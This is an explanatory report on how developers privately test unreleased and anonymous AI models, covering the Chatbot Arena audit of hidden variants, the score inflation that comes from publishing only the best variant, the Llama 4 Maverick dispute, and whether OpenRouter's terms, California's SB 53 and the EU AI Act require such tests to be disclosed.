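Researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities counted unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a voting site, by visiting it repeatedly between January and March 2025. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published that April, reported 64 whose makers they could identify and 14 whose makers they could not. Meta alone had 27 on the main leaderboard. The researchers could not see how other companies' unreleased models had scored.

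Most of these were private variants, versions of a model that a developer tests on a leaderboard without their scores being published. Cohere had a stake in the findings because its own models compete on the site. The project began with a complaint from its researchers in November 2024 that one of their models was getting fewer votes than its rivals. But they described their methods in enough detail for others to check the results.

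### How the auditors counted hidden models

The auditors collected records of about two million battles, as the site calls its comparisons, and leaderboard data on 243 public models from 42 developers. They found no private variants in this data, apparently because the site had removed those variants' battles before releasing it. They therefore wrote a program that took part in about 150 battles a day on the site, 5,864 in all.

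In each battle, the program first sent both models the question "Who are you?", sometimes adding a request to name who had trained them. It then sent a very easy question, such as what the capital of England is, voted for a tie, and recorded the names or codenames that the site displayed. Chatbot Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the ratings. A smaller crawl of about 500 battles in March covered the separate leaderboard for models that accept images.

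A sample of this size would include nearly every model that stayed on the site for long. If a model appeared in 1% of battles for a week, the chance of missing it in 1,050 sampled battles would be about 1 in 38,000. If it appeared for only a day, the chance would be 22%.

The auditors identified the makers from the models' descriptions of themselves, and looked for consistent replies because such descriptions can mislead. They had 220 answers from a model called enigma naming Google as its trainer and 73 from kronus naming Meta, but only one answer each for two of Meta's 27 variants. Six models that identified themselves as ChatGPT or as Google's were the site's own experimental routers, which pass each question to another model. The auditors recognised these by their codenames. Three of the 14 unidentified models were called dasher, dancer and prancer, like Santa's reindeer, and probably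 belonged together, but the names did not indicate the developer.

| Developer | Private variants found on the main leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Meta | 27 |
| Google | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| Nvidia | 2 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each |

These add up to 56, not 64. Including the image leaderboard, where Meta had another 16, brings the sum to 75. The paper does not explain the difference, so its total is only approximate. The count for Meta is better supported, but it is a count of codenames, not necessarily of distinct models. Cohere entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and Meta could have done the same. The crawl also covered the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, when the company had more reason than usual to test.

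### Who got the votes and the data

Developers also differed greatly in how often visitors saw their models. The auditors estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

On its busiest day in the crawl, enigma appeared in 52 of 152 battles, or 34%. OpenAI's newly released GPT-4.5 reached the same rate, while the highest for any model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the usual differences because each is a developer's highest rate from small, noisy daily samples, but noise could hardly explain a gap this large. Chatbot Arena showed new models more often and counted private variants as new, so each additional variant also took battles away from public models.

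Extra variants also bring a developer more of the visitors' prompts. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure the effect of such data, the auditors trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. The version trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version that got 70% of its training data from Chatbot Arena won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve, so the model had learned to answer this kind of prompt better without becoming more capable overall.

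### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,300. The developer submits each under its own codename, visitors cast 3,000 votes on each, and the site privately reports the scores to the developer. The developer then releases the variant with the highest score and withdraws the others. The public sees that variant's score but doesn't know that the developer tested 26 others.

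The auditors give the standard error of a score, its typical random error, as

σ ≈ 347 / √n

where n is the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, σ is about 6.3 points, so roughly two thirds of the variants will score between 1,294 and 1,306. The highest of 27 such scores will be about two standard errors too high on average, or 1,313. The chance that it is at least 10 points too high is about 80%, compared with 6% for a developer that tests only one variant.

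| Equal variants tested | Average excess with 1,000 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Thirteen points is a small advantage, equivalent to winning about 52% of votes, but scores at the top of the leaderboard are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model wins 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth. That is a lead of about 56 points over 19 places, so 13 points corresponds to roughly four places. The two identical copies of Cohere's model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

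In practice, variants are rarely identical, so most of the gain from choosing the best one is real. If the true scores of the 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a better model, and only about four are luck. The auditors' formula counts all 42 as bias. A rival that can enter only one model misses out on the 38 points because access is unequal, but the published score is still nearly accurate. Llama 4 drew public attention to a separate question, whether a model with a high score is better at anything besides winning votes.

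### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. In an announcement that Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised a leaderboard score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable model was a different version, and users soon noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's lively, emoji-filled style.

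LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, publicly released more than 2,000 battles. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta had not, however, said that the score did not apply to the public model.

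LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Picking the luckiest of several equally good variants could not explain such a large drop. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public model 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on a broader index of benchmarks, which is respectable but well short of second. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

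People often connect this dispute with the 27 private variants. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, write that Meta tested 27 and released the best. That is plausible, but the crawl can't confirm it because it recorded no scores and doesn't show which codename, if any, became the experimental version. Outsiders exposed the switch by comparing the leaderboard model's answers with the public model's, which required no knowledge of the private tests.

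### LMArena's reply

LMArena first responded on X that it published a score only for the model a developer released, so companies could not simply report their highest score. Willison was disappointed and thought this did not address the paper's point. Under that rule, a developer can still wait for the private scores and release the variant that scored highest.

LMArena followed with a longer reply that disputed six claims, but not the number of variants attributed to Meta. Its strongest objection was to a chart that seemed to show private testing adding 100 points or more. LMArena said the auditors had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, and that this width determined the result. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the chart confused real differences between variants with random error, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their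 best model. LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found an advantage of about 11 points.

The two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. The current version of the paper includes a separate calculation for identical variants, which gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 of them. That calculation uses a shortcut that overestimates the highest score, and the exact average gain is 14 points. Counting ties as half a win makes scores less noisy, which would lower the average to between 11 and 12 points if about 35% of votes are ties. For variants that really differ, the auditors now estimate a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, though one of the paper's summaries still gives about 100 for ten.

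LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as people vote on the released model. It does eventually, but not on launch day, when a score gets the most attention. If the site keeps the test votes in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000 would only reduce an average excess of 13 points to about 8.

LMArena replied that the scores of Cohere's identical copies were within the margin of error. That is correct, since two equal models with so few votes would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't address the auditors' point that a developer can benefit from this kind of error. Cohere's other test used two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. A gap that wide would be unusual for equal models, so one was probably better.

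LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The auditors had found no unreleased models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test several at once. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public for over a year. Both were partly right, because the version of the policy that LMSYS last updated in May 2024 allowed anonymous tests but did not mention testing several variants of the same model.

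LMArena's remaining two objections were about data. It said that open models supplied 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%, but the smaller figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for models with open weights gives about 39%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena was right that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, not votes from the site. The experiment shows that the data can help a model with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many points the model would gain on the leaderboard.

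Singh, Nan and colleagues stood by the audit's main conclusions at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They again presented four findings: private testing with selective publication, unequal access to data, the risk of overfitting, and the quiet removal of older models.

### What the rules say now

The site has changed its rules in response, but private testing continues. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple variants and promised a public list of retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, keeps both provisions. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and does not require anyone to publish how many each developer tested. The auditors had asked for a limit, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score.

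In its reply to the audit, LMArena said it planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule on preliminary scores applies to all developers but doesn't specify a number of votes.

The policy is firmer about the problem Llama 4 exposed, that the model tested on Arena can differ from the one released to the public. A developer can have a score published when it releases a model early on Arena if it publicly commits to making the model generally available within two weeks and confirms in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

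Arena has argued that private testing helps developers serve people better by letting them learn from users' preferences before a release. Arena also has a financial interest in keeping private testing, because it now sells evaluations to AI laboratories. It did not have that interest in 2024, when the site depended on donations.

Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which each developer ranks its own models in advance. If the votes reverse the order of two models, both get the lower of their scores, so a copy that scores well by chance gains almost nothing. They designed this for models that appear publicly on the leaderboard, and it would not affect variants that a developer withdraws before publication.

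### Counting variants without seeing their scores

Another outsider could repeat the crawl today because Arena gives every anonymous model its own label. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% may include an anonymous one. A crawl is still necessary because the published data is limited. In 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard, but those would not have included variants that never reached the leaderboard, and its current policy is to share only a portion of the data.

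The crawl's counts of unreleased models are best read as minimums. LMArena replied that it had tested nine for Cohere, which implies three or four each for OpenAI and xAI. The auditors' lists, including the image leaderboard, show six for Cohere, three for OpenAI and one for xAI. LMArena's figures cover a longer period, so the crawl may have missed fewer models than this comparison suggests.

Measuring the hidden models' strength would take far more data. The auditors' program voted for a tie every time, so its votes gave no evidence of the models' quality. Even if the auditors had judged an ordinary answer in each of the 73 battles where kronus named its maker, they could have reliably detected a lead only if it was about 120 points or more. A developer choosing among its variants may care about differences a tenth that size.

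Knowing the number of variants can still help outsiders judge a published lead. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being convincing. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed tests. Under two of their assumptions about how similar the variants were, the top model's lead on an older version of that leaderboard would still be convincing after 13 to 17 hidden attempts, but not after 27. Similarity matters because near-identical variants tend to get the same questions right, so testing more of them barely raises the chance of a lucky high score. On Chatbot Arena, different voters judge the variants on different prompts, which makes the variants' random errors more independent and the number of attempts more important. A crawl can give a minimum for that number,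 but only the developer and the platform know what the withdrawn variants scored.

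## What platform terms and disclosure laws require

OpenRouter knows who supplies the anonymous models it offers, but its users have no right to be told. Regulators in California and the European Union may learn about a powerful new model before the public does, though neither place has a rule specifically for anonymous tests. Most disclosure duties begin when a developer releases a model, and no court or regulator appears to have decided whether an anonymous public test counts as a release.

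### What OpenRouter's users agree to

Roo Code reported that in April 2025 OpenAI itself offered OpenRouter an unreleased model to try out, so the platform knew the maker from the start. Users know much less, because the stealth agreement that OpenRouter updated on 14 September 2026 lets a provider keep both its name and its origin secret. Origin presumably includes the country, which may matter to users as much as the name. The agreement sets no deadline for revealing the provider, and OpenRouter can remove a model at any time without notice. The provider may also have licensed the model from another company, so users could not always tell from the provider's name who built it.

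OpenRouter may collect users' prompts and the model's answers and share them with the provider. If the model's listing states that the provider will train on this material, the provider receives and keeps all of it, but may use it only to train, evaluate and improve that model. The agreement does not limit how long the provider may keep it.

OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and promises to forbid providers by contract from identifying users. That gives little protection to someone named in a prompt, because the provider receives any personal data the prompt contains. The agreement bans prompts containing health or financial information, and users must promise that they have every consent they need to share what they submit. A company would struggle to get proper consent from its customers when it can't tell them who will receive their data.

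The only way for users to keep a provider from training on their prompts is not to use the model. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks companies' terms, reported in July that users of stealth models now had to accept the separate agreement. It also noted that users can turn off OpenRouter's own prompt logging in their account settings. The stealth agreement has no such setting for what the provider receives.

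Two of the conditions could affect people who try to identify a model. Users may not reverse engineer a stealth model or publish "confidential technical information" about its performance. Counting the tokens in one's own requests is probably not reverse engineering, since that clause is mainly about obtaining source code, and a benchmark score that any user can reproduce is hardly confidential. But the agreement doesn't define "confidential", and OpenRouter can cut off a user if it suspects a breach or if the provider asks. Testers still published token counts and scores for Union Alpha, which appeared two days after the update.

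The promises about data also differ from one test to the next. According to OpenRouter's entry for Ox Alpha, the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, and that the coding tool OpenCode advertised the same model with no retention at all. Wallstreetcn reported that OpenCode promised no retention and no training for Union Alpha. Someone who used Ox Alpha through both services therefore received two different promises about the same model and could check neither. They could complain to the platform about a broken promise, but they did not know which company was responsible for keeping it.

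### Whether a test counts as deployment in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The state Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

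California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date and intended uses, and the languages and kinds of output it supports. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Publishing such a report would end most anonymous tests on the first day, because outsiders could match its date and description with a new entry on OpenRouter even if it left out the codename. A report on a model like GPT-4o would also reveal its spoken output, which visitors to Chatbot Arena had no way to discover.

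SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". If an anonymous test falls within this exception, the developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model in the ordinary way.

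Tests on Arena fit the exception well, because visitors come to compare models and the developer gets their votes. The fit is weaker for tests on OpenRouter, which recommended Ox Alpha for "production workloads" in its entry and whose users processed trillions of tokens with it. Most of them were probably just using a free model, though its maker may have regarded the whole week as an evaluation.

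The exception doesn't specify whose purpose counts, how many people may have access, or for how long. It seems more natural to read it as referring to the developer's purpose, since the developer makes the model available. However, the legislators may have had only professional testers in mind, and a court might be reluctant to let a developer avoid the report by calling a free release to the public an evaluation. No California court or agency appears to have decided the question.

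Many codenamed models are probably too small for SB 53 to apply. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Ox Alpha uses 18 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed about 930 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers have typically reported tens of trillions. Ox Alpha was therefore almost certainly below the threshold, in which case its maker did not have to file a report, however "deploy" is interpreted.

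SB 53 also applies before any deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. An official could therefore learn about a dangerous model while it is still being used only internally. But the summary covers only risk, so it might not mention a new ability like speech, and it need not mention a planned anonymous test. The public can't request these summaries because the law exempts them from the state's public records act.

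Three months is also long compared with an anonymous test. OpenAI had a version of GPT-4o at least seven weeks before gpt2-chatbot appeared, and confirmed the connection about two weeks after it appeared. If summaries arrived every thirteen weeks, the chance of one falling within those nine weeks would be about 70%. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but these are events like a loss of control that injures someone, which a successful test wouldn't normally involve.

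### Whether a test counts as placing on the market in the EU

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in the text. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through APIs and cloud services. A stealth model that people in Europe can use for free through OpenRouter, but only in return for their data, seems to meet this definition.

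The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes prototypes used before that point. Both exclusions end once the developer places the model on the market, so calling a model a prototype doesn't settle whether a public test does that.

The exclusion for testing also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A developer can test an AI system in the real world without it counting as on the market by using a regulatory sandbox, a trial supervised by a public authority, or by following the Act's rules for testing high-risk systems. Under those rules, an authority must approve the plan, and the test can last six months and be extended once. Participants must give informed consent and receive contact details for the provider or its legal representative, which would make anonymity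 difficult. The rules cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so developers of most chatbots and game-playing programs could not use them.

The Act also defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark", which a developer using a codename arguably doesn't do. On a strict reading, a company could escape its duties by leaving its name off the model, which the legislators can hardly have intended. A court could avoid that result by treating the codename as the developer's own name for the model. The Commission's FAQ repeats the definition without discussing codenames, and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. That court does not appear to have ruled on an anonymous test.

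If such a test places a general-purpose model on the EU market, the developer must publish a summary of the training data and prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. The summary would be difficult to publish without revealing who made the model. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

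### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system by the time they first interact with it, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus did not change its substance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, define its scope.

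Article 50 does not give people a right to know which AI system they are using or who made it. Visitors to Arena and OpenRouter already know that they are dealing with an AI, so the disclosure it requires would add nothing for them. It could matter much more to game players. If a company repeated the AlphaGo Master test in the EU and Article 50 applied, the company would have to tell opponents by the start of their first game that the account belonged to a program. AlphaStar's opponents had opted in knowing that they might meet an AI, but they did not know in which game. It is unclear whether such a general warning would be enough.

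The Act exempts AI systems that a laboratory develops and uses solely for scientific research. Meta could have argued that this exemption covered Cicero, but the argument would be harder to make for a chatbot that the developer plans to sell.

### Telling the Commission about the most capable models

The duty to notify the Commission is the EU rule most likely to bring an anonymous model to an official's attention before the model is attributed to its developer. It applies to general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this level of capability if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this level, or of learning that it will.

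Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they could notify the Commission well before the public sees the model. The notification has to show that the model meets the condition, but it need not give a codename or mention a planned anonymous test. A Commission official might therefore know that a company was training a very large model without connecting it to a new entry on OpenRouter. The Commission must also publish a list of these models, but the Act sets no deadline for adding a model, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

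The duty would not cover many smaller models. By the same rule of thumb, Ox Alpha would have needed about 93 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, so it may well have been below the threshold for this duty too. OpenRouter could report such models itself, because it knows the provider and the codename. But SB 53 puts its reporting duties on developers, so OpenRouter does not have to tell California officials whose model it is offering.

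### Whether developers should be allowed to test anonymously

Developers defend anonymity as a way to get unbiased reactions, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar. Arena defends private testing as a way to learn what people prefer. The case for anonymity is strongest on a voting site, where many choices between two answers are close. It is weaker if users guess who made the system, as they did with Hunter Alpha.

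Critics object that users can't judge the risk of sending their data to a company they can't identify. Constantin stressed that Ox Alpha's users did not know whose servers the model ran on, while its provider kept every prompt. SiliconANGLE noted that in January 2025 the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. A US company's lawyers might have wanted to consider whether its programmers could send technical material to Z.ai, but they had no confirmation until 26 August that Z.ai was the recipient.

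Secrecy may also reduce the time outsiders have to prepare for a new capability. The California Legislature said in SB 53's findings that it wanted the law to track the most advanced AI research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. It also argued that prompt incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. The findings don't discuss anonymous tests, but their case for early information applies to them. While the maker is unknown, outsiders can't ask it what safety tests it ran or know which company's products may soon have the same ability.

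An anonymous test shortens outsiders' warning by the whole anonymity period if the developer would otherwise have offered the same preview under its own name. But if the developer would otherwise have kept the model private until launch, the test gives them that much more warning, because they can at least try the model. A ban on anonymous tests could therefore leave the public with less warning.

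A confidential notice to a regulator would avoid much of this conflict. A developer could give an official the codename and the results of its safety tests before the model appeared, and users' reactions would stay unbiased because they still wouldn't know the maker. Protecting users without weakening the test would be harder. Knowing the provider's country would help them judge the risk to their data, but it would also help them guess the maker. With Ox Alpha, naming China would have ruled out OpenAI and Anthropic and left Z.ai and Xiaomi as the leading candidates.
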